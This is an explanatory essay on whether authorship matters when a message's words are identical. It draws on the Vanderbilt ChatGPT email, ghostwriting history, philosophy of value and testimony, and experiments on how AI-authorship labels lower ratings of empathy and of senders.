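# Why it matters who wrote something when the words are equally good

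## What could differ between two messages with the same words?

Readers often care who wrote a message, and some would still care if another author had written exactly the same words. Whether they have good reason to is a question for both the philosophy of value and the philosophy of testimony, which studies what happens when one person tells another something and invites them to rely on it. Psychologists approach the question by giving people the same text but naming different authors. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to generate text on request, have made the question a practical one. Anyone can now get a fluent apology, love letter or condolence note in seconds, and readers often rate such text higher than text written by people.

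### The Vanderbilt email

An early public quarrel over such a message began at Vanderbilt University in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. After a gunman killed three students and injured five other people at Michigan State University, the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Peabody College, Vanderbilt's school of education, sent the college a 297-word email on 16 February. Two deans and a graduate assistant signed the email, which said that the "recent Michigan shootings" were "a tragic reminder of the importance of taking care of each other" and that creating a safe and inclusive environment takes ongoing effort. BuzzFeed News reported in *Vanderbilt University Staff Apologized For Using AI To Write An Email* that a line at the bottom read "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023."

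Perrotta (2023), in *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, gathered the reactions for the student newspaper, the Vanderbilt Hustler. One critic saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness. Samuel Lu, a second-year student, found the message hard to take seriously because the sender did not "take the time to put their genuine thoughts and feelings into words". Joseph Sexton, a final-year student, asked whether the office would do the same after the death of a Vanderbilt student, and thought it wrong "whether ChatGPT provided a single word or the entire spiel". Jackson Davis instead thought that universities routinely issue empty statements, and that this one merely made that obvious.

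Nicole Joseph, the associate dean who ran the office, apologised the next day for how her office had produced the email, but she stood by its content. She wrote that using ChatGPT was "poor judgment" and contradicted the college's values "in a time of sorrow", but that her office still believed in the email's message of inclusivity. Camilla Benbow, the dean of the college, said that the email had skipped the usual layers of review. She added in a statement to CBS News (*Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting*) that it had "missed the crucial need for personal connection and empathy". Benbow opened a review, and Joseph and the assistant dean, Hasina Mohyuddin, stepped back from their posts. The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023) reported that both returned on 11 April.

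The episode is weak evidence that authorship alone made the difference, because the text itself had faults. It referred to several Michigan shootings when there had been only one. The body of the email mentioned Peabody once and used no other term specific to Vanderbilt. The Week, in *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email*, cited the Washington Post's observation that the email didn't direct students to any campus service for support. A human author could have sent the same email and drawn some of the same complaints. The usual way of writing such letters is also less personal than the critics implied. The philosopher Kelly Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, points out that administrators normally find similar letters and follow them, and colleagues then check and lightly edit the draft.

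### Older cases

Complaints of this kind are much older than chatbots. Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the ‘AI slop’ debate was over 100*, traces the word "ghostwriting" to a 1908 newspaper story from Lincoln, Nebraska, about an anonymous writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with her book. In the late nineteenth century a sculptor went to court to deny that an assistant, whom the press called a "ghost", had finished works sold under the sculptor's name. The judge said that an artist may honestly accept some mechanical help but that beyond some point the help becomes dishonest, and he made the sculptor model a bust on the spot. Historians still dispute whether Abraham Lincoln or his secretary John Hay wrote the admired letter of condolence sent under Lincoln's name in 1864 to Lydia Bixby, a Boston widow, although its words are the same either way.

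Few people feel cheated by a greeting card, even though the sender only chose and signed a mass-produced verse by a stranger. That seems at first to count against all this unease, but presumably nobody thought the sender wrote the verse.

A dispute over form letters comes closer than the Vanderbilt email to a case of identical words. In 2004 Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, admitted that a machine had signed his letters to the families of soldiers killed in combat. He said he "wrote and approved" the more than 1,000 letters, according to The Independent's *Donald Rumsfeld and the myths of war*. If that is right, hand-signed copies would have had the same text and the same approval, and the only difference would have been the few seconds he spent signing each one. Members of Congress from both parties still objected. Senator Chuck Hagel said that "some personal attention" was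 the least one could expect, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Rumsfeld to sign condolence letters*. Rumsfeld promised to sign every letter himself, the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House Stands By Beleaguered Rumsfeld*.

Joe Cobos, a retired Marine whose son was then serving in the Marines, thought the critics were asking for the wrong thing. In *A Marine's Father Speaks*, on the HMM-364 website, he wrote that letters from secretaries, senators and governors are all form letters, whoever signs them, and that Rumsfeld did not know his son. A letter from the men in his son's unit would be "a treasure and a comfort". Hagel asked for a little of an important man's time, but Cobos wanted to hear from people who had known his son, and a letter signed by Rumsfeld himself would not have given him that.

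### One letter and three writers

Real cases mix these things together, so a constructed one is useful. Ruth's brother Daniel has died after a long illness through which she nursed him. A week later a letter arrives from her old friend Anna:

> I was so sorry to hear about Daniel. I keep thinking of him singing while he cooked. You looked after him better than anyone could have. I'm here whenever you want company.

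In the first version, Anna wrote the letter herself over an evening, after throwing away two drafts. In the second, she paid a professional letter writer and explained who had died, who had nursed him, and that he used to sing in the kitchen. In the third, she typed the same facts into an LLM and used the letter it produced. In all three, Anna read the letter, signed it and posted it, and the wording and punctuation are identical.

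Ruth learns a good deal about Anna from the letter Anna composed. Of everything Anna could have remembered, she thought of the singing. She had watched Ruth nursing Daniel and judged that Ruth did it well. Anna also gave Ruth an evening she could have spent on something else.

The hired writer's letter still conveys Anna's memory of the singing, since Anna supplied it. The writer may have added the praise because people who have nursed a relative like to hear it, and Anna left it in. Ruth can infer that Anna does not disagree with the praise and thought the occasion worth a fee, but the careful thought came from a stranger who was paid for it.

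From the LLM's letter, Ruth learns roughly what she would have learned about Anna from the hired writer's letter, except for what paying the fee would have shown. The praise is there because similar sentences are common in letters of condolence, and nobody spent an evening writing it.

Weirich would place the main loss between the first letter and the other two. She compares the Vanderbilt email with an apology that a mother writes for her teenager, and with sympathy that a university buys from a freelancer. Recipients could reasonably feel let down in those cases too, although a person chose every word. On her account, they are disappointed because the author is not "bound up in the relationship". She also describes a man who sends a new partner the love letter he wrote for the last one. He is the right author, but he was thinking of someone else when he wrote it.

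TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, sees a further loss in the third letter. A reader of human writing can ask its author what a phrase meant, what else the author considered, and whether the author still believes it. TsviBT argues that LLM text, as of 2025, had no such thinker behind it. Ruth could in principle find the hired writer and ask why "better than anyone" seemed right. If she asked the LLM, she would get a fluent answer, but on TsviBT's view it would not report any thinking that had led to the phrase. TsviBT adds that even if LLMs turned out to have minds, their text would still not be the testimony of the person who sends it. That point also applies to the hired writer's letter, so the essay is closer to Weirich's view than its title suggests.

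### What stays fixed and what varies

*Quality of content* is how good a text is when a reader judges it by its words alone, for accuracy, clarity, tact and fit with the situation. The three letters have the same quality of content, but at least four other things can differ between them.

*Attention* is the time and thought that a writer gave to one reader and could have used elsewhere, as when a teacher stays late to write a page of comments on one pupil's essay. *Accountability* means being the one whom others can question, correct and blame for what a text says, like the electrician whose name is on a safety certificate. *Reciprocity* means that each side can affect, need, refuse and answer the other, as with two neighbours who feed each other's cats and can each say no. *Relationship* is the particular history and standing between two parties, which is why "Home safe?" means something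 different from a mother than from a taxi app.

A message can have some of these goods without others. A clerk can take responsibility for a letter to a customer they will never meet, and a father with advanced dementia is still a father although he can no longer reply.

Ruth's three letters differ most in how much effort and attention went into them. Anna signed all three, so she is at least formally accountable for each. People who sign words that others wrote sometimes try to blame the writer. Anderson recalls that Kristi Noem, the former US Secretary of Homeland Security, blamed a ghostwriter for the suggestion in her memoir that she had met Kim Jong Un. Ruth and Anna also have their friendship, with its give and take, whichever letter arrives, but the letters differ in whether their words grew out of it. If a chatbot sent the letter in its own name and Anna had no part in it, accountability,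 reciprocity and relationship would all be in doubt.

All of this concerns the *actual source* of a text, meaning who or what produced it. Readers respond to the *presumed source*, meaning who or what they believe produced it. At Vanderbilt, a footnote in small print changed the presumed source of the email without changing the text above it. Mahoning Matters, a local news site, said the email looked "heartfelt" on the surface, before the footnote.

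The two can also differ without anyone noticing. Student reporters ran the Vanderbilt messages through a detection tool that OpenAI had just released, and it rated the first email as likely to be AI-generated and Joseph's apology as very unlikely to be. But OpenAI warned that the tool caught only 26% of AI-written text, so the result for the apology proved little. Ruth might mistakenly treasure an LLM's sentences as Anna's, or suspect that an LLM wrote a letter Anna spent an evening writing.

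### The argument that the author cannot matter

Against all this stands a simple argument, which TsviBT sets out in order to reject it. A reader meets only the text. If two texts are identical, their effects on the reader are identical, so it cannot matter what went on in the author, or whether there was an author at all. In the language of probability, the text "screens off" its source. With T for the text, S for the actual source and E for the effect on the reader,

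P(E | T, S) = P(E | T),

which means that once the text is fixed, the source makes no further difference to the effect. Some people go further and hold that a fair reader should judge the text alone.

For some kinds of writing, it hardly matters who the author is. A mathematical proof, for example, is just as good if a machine wrote it. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a listener who hears a surprising claim about rocks. The listener thinks the claim is 90% probable if a famous geologist asserts it without giving reasons, but 10% probable if a teenage delinquent does. Once a speaker lays out the whole argument, the speaker's standing should count for little, because the listener can examine the reasons directly.

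A letter of condolence, by contrast, contains claims about the writer's own mind and intentions, such as "I keep thinking of him" and "I'm here whenever you want company." Like the geologist's bare claim, these come with no argument that Ruth could check, so most of her evidence for them is that Anna wrote them.

The equation also leaves out what the reader believes. Two readers can see the same words and react differently because they presume different sources, as anyone at Vanderbilt could who stopped before the small print. A defender of the argument can repair it by adding the presumed source, B:

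P(E | T, B, S) = P(E | T, B).

The repaired claim is much more plausible. If Ruth is sure Anna wrote the letter, she will feel the same comfort as she reads it whether she is right or wrong. But the claim covers only the moment of reading. A month later Ruth may ask Anna about the line on how well she nursed Daniel, and Anna will either remember what she saw and meant or have to make something up. And while Ruth's comfort lasts, it depends partly on a belief about how Anna spent her evening, which may be false.

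### Wanting the letter to be from her

Whether that falsehood matters if Ruth never finds out depends on how she values Anna's authorship. Authorship has *value as a means* when Ruth learns something useful from knowing who wrote the letter, for instance that she can ring Anna at a bad hour. It has *value for its own sake* if Ruth just wants the letter to be from Anna. To tell these apart, suppose Ruth already knows for certain that Anna cares, remembers Daniel and will come when asked. Ruth can then learn nothing about Anna from the letter. If she would still rather have Anna's letter than the LLM's, she wants it for some reason other than information.

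Defenders of the opposing argument have a reply here too, which goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore. He held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself, so anything exactly like it must have the same intrinsic value. Ruth's three letters are exactly alike. If the only way to value a letter for its own sake is to value it for its internal features, her preference looks like a mistake.

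Christine Korsgaard argued in 1983 that this view treats two distinctions as one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. One is between valuing something as a means and valuing it for its own sake. The other is between value that depends on a thing's own properties and value that depends on its relations to other things. If the distinctions are separate, people can value a thing for its own sake because of its history. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) give the examples of an original work of art, as opposed to a copy, and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana.

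They also consider the objection that an admirer wants the dress only as a means of feeling connected to Diana. They answer that a wish for connection may explain how the admirer came to value the dress, but that does not mean the admirer values it as a useful object. Ruth could give the same answer if someone told her that she wants Anna's letter only for the reassurance.

Not everyone accepts that an object can have this sort of value. On a view that the encyclopedia associates with W. D. Ross, only facts are good for their own sake. The good thing would then be the fact that Anna sat down and thought about Ruth, and the paper would matter as a trace of it. This makes little practical difference to Ruth, since on either view the LLM's letter lacks something that Anna's has. It is harder to say which relations deserve this kind of regard, since a letter is also related to the postbox it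 went through, and nobody values it for that.

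## Does comfort lose value when people learn that an AI wrote it?

Ruth is invented, so her case can't show how people in general react on learning that kind words came from a machine. Psychologists have studied this question with thousands of people. Their first problem is separating the effect of the words from the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote them. An LLM usually words its reply differently from a stranger, so if people rate the two replies differently, the reason could be either the wording or what they believe about its source.

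### Separating the words from the label

Researchers can separate the effect of a reply's words from the effect of its stated source, which is what readers are told about who wrote it. To do this, they vary the stated source independently of the actual source, which changes the words. Some readers then get an AI's reply labeled as human, and others get a human's reply labeled as AI.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, ran a clear version of this design. They took 65 questions that patients had posted on AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians answer medical questions. For each question they had one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 people in the United States read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The average ratings were:

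| Actual source | Stated source: physician | Stated source: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Within a row the words are the same and only the label differs. Within a column the label is the same and the words differ. The *label effect* is the change in a reader's rating that comes only from being told that an AI or a human wrote the text. If R(T, B) is the average rating of text T among readers who hear that its source is B, the label effect for T is

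L(T) = R(T, human) − R(T, AI).

The chatbot label lowered ratings of ChatGPT's replies by 0.35 points, from 3.65 to 3.30, and ratings of the physicians' replies by 0.25 points, from 2.58 to 2.33. Under the same label, ChatGPT's replies scored about a whole point higher than the physicians'. Ruben and colleagues found no sign that the label mattered more for one kind of text than for the other. When both labels were true, ChatGPT's replies still scored higher, at 3.30 against 2.58.

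The estimate of the label's effect is less reliable than the estimate of the wording's effect. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept only those who passed several checks, including naming the stated author correctly. Of those, 978 had seen the physician label and only 476 the chatbot label. If the groups started out equal in size, people who saw the chatbot label failed the checks far more often, and those who passed may have been unusual. But among the people kept under each label, similar numbers had read ChatGPT's and the physicians' replies, so this problem hardly affects the comparison of the wording.

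ChatGPT's lead is also partly due to how hurried the physicians' replies seemed. Research assistants who didn't know the sources scored the physicians' replies 2.42 out of 3 for seeming hurried, and ChatGPT's 1.11. They also found more reassurance and more acknowledgement of the patient's feelings in ChatGPT's replies. The psychologist Mark Thornton gives a more general explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. LLMs learn from a vast number of human attempts to console and advise, and he thinks their replies resemble an average of those attempts, without the flaws of any single one. He compares this to a livestock fair in 1906 where hundreds of people guessed the weight of a cow and the average was more accurate than most of the individual guesses.

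### Comfort for one's own troubles

To the raters in that experiment, the patients were imaginary. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had already used the crossed design with people who had a problem of their own. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with, then got a reply from another person or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, under a true or a false label. The AI's words made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. The two effects roughly cancelled out. When the labels were true, people felt equally heard by humans and by the AI, as summarised in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). Cheryl Wakslak said in Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy* that people who felt more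 positively about AI penalised it less.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the label more closely by varying it but not the actual writer. In nine studies with 6,282 people, they labelled AI-generated replies as coming from a human or from an AI. In the first study, the researchers told participants that their partner was either an AI or another participant. Participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while the partner supposedly wrote. Both groups then got a reply from an LLM instructed to respond to that particular experience and to show all three parts of empathy: understanding what someone feels (cognitive), feeling it with them (affective) and caring about their wellbeing (motivational).

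Each person in this study got a reply to their own story, so no two people read quite the same text, although news reports called the replies identical. The model, its instructions and the wait were the same in both groups, and labels were assigned at random, so the replies should have been equally good on average. The difference in ratings can therefore be attributed to the label.

People with the human label rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and they reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The difference in rated empathy in the first study was d = 0.34. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual ratings. At 0.34, a randomly chosen person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the AI-label group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made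 no difference. The effect also appeared with longer and shorter replies, different delays, conversations of several turns and other LLMs. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study at Stanford with a newer model and 272 people and found a somewhat larger effect, d = 0.47.

The AI label lowered ratings of some parts of empathy more than others. In one set of studies, Rubin and colleagues told the LLM to stress a single part. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that people rated replies showing only understanding almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI. Under the AI label, ratings fell most for replies that expressed shared feeling or concern. Zhao's replication found a similar pattern, with clear drops for affective empathy (shared feeling)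 and motivational empathy (concern) and a smaller, statistically uncertain drop for cognitive empathy (understanding).

This fits the earlier difference between an argument, which readers can check for themselves, and a claim about the writer's own mind. Someone who reads "You sound guilty as well as sad" knows whether that is right, whoever wrote it. But "My heart aches for you" is true only if the writer feels something like sorrow, and the label is directly relevant to whether the writer feels that.

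Rubin and colleagues told some people that a human had written their reply, then asked how much they thought an AI had helped. Those who suspected more help found the reply less empathic and less supportive. But the researchers didn't assign suspicion at random, so some people may have disliked the reply first and then concluded that an AI had helped write it. Zhao found a link in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant in her smaller sample.

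Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, avoided this problem by including AI help as one of the labels. They presented medical advice as the work of a human, an AI, or a human with an AI. Readers found the advice less empathic under the AI label than under the human label (d = 0.27), and the joint label lowered the rating almost as much (d = 0.26). Ratings of reliability fell by similar amounts. Ratings of how easy the advice was to understand did not change, perhaps because readers could judge that from the text itself.

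### Does it matter whose trouble it is?

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, seem to contradict these results. They concluded from two preregistered experiments that the wording of a comforting text matters much more than beliefs about its author. Their raters were onlookers who read short pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be about to end, some written by people and some by GPT-4, and scored them for overall quality and for the three parts of empathy. GPT-4's advice scored higher on quality (d = 0.41 in the first experiment), understanding and concern, but not on shared feeling. In the first experiment, the authorship label made no significant difference to any of the four scores.

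But that doesn't show that the label had no effect. Across four scores and two kinds of text, the average was lower under the AI label than under the human label in all eight comparisons. For GPT-4's advice, for example, rated quality fell from 4.13 to 3.91 on a five-point scale. Festor and colleagues counted a result only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. The result for overall quality would arise by chance 3.8% of the time, so it missed their threshold but would have met the usual one of 5%.

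In their second experiment, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added an icon. The AI label now clearly lowered ratings of both overall quality (d = 0.26) and emotional empathy, their term for shared feeling (d = 0.21). Its effects on understanding and concern missed the 1% threshold but would again have met the usual one. They concluded that every measure except overall quality resisted an anti-AI bias, which leaves out their own result for emotional empathy.

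In the first experiment, Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of the 931 participants because they could not correctly recall their instructions. The researchers suspected that the label had been too easy to overlook, which probably weakened its effect. Excluding people who missed the label makes sense, but it can also upset the balance that random assignment created. The AI-label group ended up with 268 people, the human-label group with 218, and the group without a label with only 155.

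The choice of texts may also have affected the results. From a larger collection, Festor and colleagues considered only texts whose writers, human or GPT-4, had been told to sound human. They then picked the 50 human and 50 GPT-4 texts that earlier readers had thought most human. This kept differences in style small, but raters who saw an AI label on a very human-sounding text may have remembered the label without believing it. The recall question could not detect this because it tested only memory.

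Onlookers do rate an AI's replies lower when they are clearly labelled as AI-written. Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran four experiments in which 556 people in total compared an AI's reply with a human's reply to the same short account of a good or bad experience. In two of the experiments, some raters saw true labels and the others saw none. Without labels, the AI's replies scored 0.65 points higher on a five-point scale than those of people picked for their compassionate replies, and 0.83 points higher than those of trained crisis-line volunteers. With labels, these leads shrank to 0.27 and 0.38. The volunteers may not have been at their best, because they were trained for telephone calls but had to reply in writing.

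Ovsyannikova and colleagues never put a false label on a reply, so these results can't show whether the labels lowered the AI's ratings or raised the human ones. Either way, raters with no personal stake treated the two sources differently once they knew which replies came from the AI.

Being the recipient therefore doesn't explain the disagreement by itself. It might make the penalty larger, since the effects were 0.34 and 0.47 among Rubin's and Zhao's recipients, while the clear effects among Festor's onlookers were 0.21 and 0.26. But the experiments also differed in their texts, their questions and how prominent the label was, and none showed the same reply with the same label to both the person in trouble and a stranger. Prominence better explains the contrast between Festor and colleagues' two experiments, because the raters were onlookers in both.

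### How large the two effects are

*A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* (2026), by Ong and colleagues, combines results from several recent papers to compare ratings of AI and human replies, and ratings of replies labelled as AI or human. The first comparison favoured AI replies by g = 0.54, based on 19 effect sizes, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026). Hedges' g is nearly the same as Cohen's d, with a correction for small samples. At 0.54, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 65% of the time. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* also found higher ratings for AI in its own new data, where replies from three LLMs averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for replies from people.

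*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), the review that accompanies the meta-analysis, concludes that people find a text less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it. In the experiments that reported clear label effects on empathy as d values, the effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.47, so the penalty is probably somewhat smaller than the advantage of the AI's words. An AI reply labelled as such should therefore do about as well as a stranger's reply or slightly better. Yin and colleagues found roughly this among recipients, as did Ovsyannikova and colleagues among onlookers.

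### Choosing a human and rating the AI higher

In all these experiments, the researchers chose whose reply people got. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose, and always told them truthfully whether a human or an AI had written the reply. In the first study, participants imagined themselves in a series of painful situations, such as going to visit their father to finally tell him how much they care, and finding that he has died in his sleep. After each situation, they picked a reply from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", then read and rated it.

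People picked the human deck in 57.1% of trials in the first study, 57.8% in the second and 62.1% in the third, yet they rated the AI's replies higher in all three. On a seven-point scale, the difference was almost 0.9 points in the first study, where five undergraduate research assistants had each written 40 replies. It was only about 0.2 in the third, which used the more carefully selected human replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments. Participants also thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies, perhaps because they answered the question as if the AI were a person.

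In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives for which they would welcome an empathetic reply. They chose whether they wanted each reply from a human or an AI, knowing that they would really get replies to two of them. They chose a human for 58.4% of the situations. About a quarter of people chose the AI for most of their situations, about a quarter split their choices evenly, and the rest chose a human for most. When the replies arrived, people who got one of each again rated the AI's as more empathetic and felt more heard after reading it, by about a quarter of a point. So the pattern holds for real troubles too, although the preference for humans was moderate and many people did not share it.

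In Wenger and colleagues' studies, people rated an AI reply only when they had asked for one, and they may have asked mainly when they expected to like it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about a recent emotional experience. They then randomly assigned each participant to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, and participants knew which they had got. The AI's support did better than the human's only among people who had preferred the AI. The higher ratings in Wenger and colleagues' studies may therefore partly reflect who chose the AI, and when.

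People could have good reasons both to choose a human and to rate the AI's text higher, a result Wenger and colleagues call a paradox. They may, for instance, guess wrongly about what they will get. Before their conversations, Shi and colleagues' participants expected more emotional support from a human than from an AI (d = 0.43), and those expectations were among the best predictors of whom they chose. They also expected a human to judge them more (d = 0.71), which drew some people to the AI. Talking with an AI made people more willing to choose one again, including people who had wanted a human, as one would expect if some of them had underestimated it.

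People may also want something from a human that ratings of the text don't measure. Rubin and colleagues let participants choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Many chose to wait, and ScienceBlog's *People Prefer Human Empathy Over AI, Even When Identical* reported that some were willing to wait days or weeks. Those who chose the human said they wanted someone who would really understand, share their feelings and care. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious, and some wanted to avoid another person's judgement.

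Some participants chose to wait so that a human would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply, so a wrong guess about the quality of the reply can't explain their choice. They wanted a person to know what had happened to them, and better wording from an LLM wouldn't give them that.

The humans in these studies were all strangers to the reader: students, online participants, physicians on a forum and crisis-line volunteers. They could give some attention and perhaps some sympathy, but they had no history with the reader and would probably never hear from them again. Daryl Cameron, one of Wenger's co-authors, said in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that he might accept less skilful empathy from someone he knew really well, though he called it an open question how people would weigh that bond against good support in the moment. None of these experiments offered a choice like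 Ruth's, between a letter from Anna and one from an LLM.

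## How do people judge someone who had an AI write a personal message?

In the third version of Ruth's letter, Anna signed words that an LLM had written. If Ruth found out, she might think less of Anna as well as the letter. The experiments on empathy hardly examined how people judge the sender, because the replies came from strangers or from an AI answering in its own name. When people write to a friend or a colleague with an LLM's help, they send the message under their own name, and readers who learn of the help can hold it against them.

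### What readers think when nobody mentions AI

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 people in the United States to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. Each person read one of four emails: thanks from a close friend, an application from a nanny, a cover letter from a data analyst, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four. Readers then rated Alex on ten traits, including friendliness, sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers varied only what they told readers about how Alex had produced the email:

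| What readers learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote all of it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

Zero is the average across all readers of the same email, and one unit is a standard deviation of the trait ratings. The first and last rows differ by d = 1.69. About 88% of the time, a randomly chosen reader who knew Alex wrote the email would think better of Alex than a randomly chosen reader who knew a chatbot wrote it.

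That is several times as large as the effects of labels on comforting replies, which ranged from 0.21 to 0.47. One likely reason is that these readers were judging a person. An email is evidence of its sender's diligence or creativity only if the sender wrote it, so ratings on several of the ten traits were bound to fall. Zhu and Molnar also described an extreme case, in which Alex only sent the chatbot's text.

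The second row is more surprising because readers who were told nothing about AI thought as well of Alex as readers who knew Alex had written every word. They did so even though 46% of participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

Readers in the third row knew that the email might be a chatbot's. To estimate how likely they thought this was, Zhu and Molnar treated their impression as a weighted average of the two certain cases. If p is the probability that a chatbot wrote the email, then

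impression when unsure = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94).

Setting this equal to 0.13 gives a p of about one in five (Zhu and Molnar report 19.4%). They consider such readers too generous, given how many people use these tools. But the 46% is a share of people, and the readers were judging a single email. Participants had used a chatbot for messages on an average of 2.25 of the previous 14 days, or 16% of days, and they presumably wrote other messages unaided on those days, so one in five may be a reasonable guess. Zhu and Molnar also point out that readers may have given Alex the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation seemed worse than being fooled. The readers who were told nothing are better evidence that people don't suspect AI. Their impression of Alex was 0.43, and it would have been about 0.13 if they had allowed for even a one-in-five chance of AI use.

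Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment with 654 people and more casual writing, including a dating profile and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that the results were the same. Readers who knew about the AI also thought the sender had spent less time and mental effort, and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. Their judgments of mental effort and accuracy statistically accounted for the whole penalty, although some readers may have disliked the sender first and inferred the lack of effort afterwards.

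In a summary on the University of Michigan's website, Molnar writes that people who used AI at least every other day were slightly more forgiving when they knew a sender had used it. When they didn't know who had written a message, they were no more suspicious than anyone else. Molnar told Dolan that university teachers are very different, since watching for AI is now part of their job and some see it in writing that is entirely human. He is now testing whether high stakes, such as grades or hiring, make people watchful.

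### Less warm, or actually cold?

Learning about the AI might make a sender look bad, or it might only remove a reason for thinking well of them. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tried to tell these apart. They asked readers how likely a warm person would be to write a given message, and how likely a cold person would be, each on a scale from 1 to 9. With w and c for the two answers, the score

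v = w / (w + c)

measures what the message reveals about its sender. At 0.5 it reveals nothing. Higher scores point to a warm sender and lower ones to a cold sender. Suppose a reader answers 8 and 2 for an apology, which gives 0.8, but would answer 6 and 4 after learning that AI helped. The score is then 0.6, so the apology still counts in the sender's favour, but for less.

In the first study, 119 people imagined receiving a message from a friend, John, after a neighbourhood event had drawn harsh criticism. John either apologised or blamed the reader, and some readers saw a line saying that AI had helped with parts of the message. Readers who didn't see that line took the apology as stronger evidence that John was warm and the blame as stronger evidence that he was cold. A second study added messages of thanks and boasts. The AI label made people who thanked or apologised seem less warm,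 but not people who boasted or blamed. This suggests that the effect wasn't just a general dislike of people who use AI, which would have lowered the ratings of all of them.

*U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports a related University of Michigan result from December 2026: readers doubt that an AI-written message is authentic more often when it is positive than when it is negative. Khadpe and colleagues' account explains why kind words lose value when an AI helps write them, but it also implies that hostile words should become less revealing. The difference may arise because people often have a reason to pretend to be grateful or sorry, but much less often have a reason to pretend to be hostile.

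Weaker evidence of the sender's good qualities doesn't fully explain how people judge messages written entirely by an AI. Zhu and Molnar asked readers to describe their first impressions of Alex. Among readers who knew that Alex wrote the email, 11.8% of the words were positive and 0.8% negative. Among those who knew that a chatbot wrote it, 6.1% were positive and 3.2% negative. If using the chatbot had only removed evidence of Alex's good qualities, readers would have had less to praise but no new reason to criticise. One reader would have been "very upset and hurt" that Alex hadn't taken the time to say thank you in person after everything the reader had done. This is a complaint about Alex's conduct, because Alex owed the reader thanks and left the writing to a chatbot. John gave his readers less cause for this complaint because he had help with only parts of his message.

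### The kind of message and the amount of help

According to an article from the University of Guelph, Claessens and colleagues asked people to judge a sender who used AI for ideas and feedback, did not copy its text, and was open about all of this. For love letters, wedding vows and apologies, people still judged the sender less moral, less warm and less authentic than someone who had used no AI. They reacted less harshly to its use for computer code and dinner recipes, which people can test for themselves.

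In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan read texts of six kinds, from encyclopedia entries to letters, and rate the author of each. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences, and asked for the ratings again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, and the researchers highlighted sentences at random, so the quality of the AI's supposed contribution could not vary with its size.

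The more AI text the researchers said a piece contained, the lower readers rated its author for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Ratings fell most for messages to other people, which were an email to a friend after a long silence, a letter of thanks, and a letter to a friend in hospital. Compared with factual descriptions, these messages lowered the author's ratings for caring and likability by about half a point more on a seven-point scale, and for trustworthiness by about a third of a point more. Competence ratings, however, fell less for these messages than for factual descriptions. Readers seem to have doubted the letter writers' feelings more than their ability, while for factual texts they often worried that the author lacked expertise or had not checked what the AI wrote.

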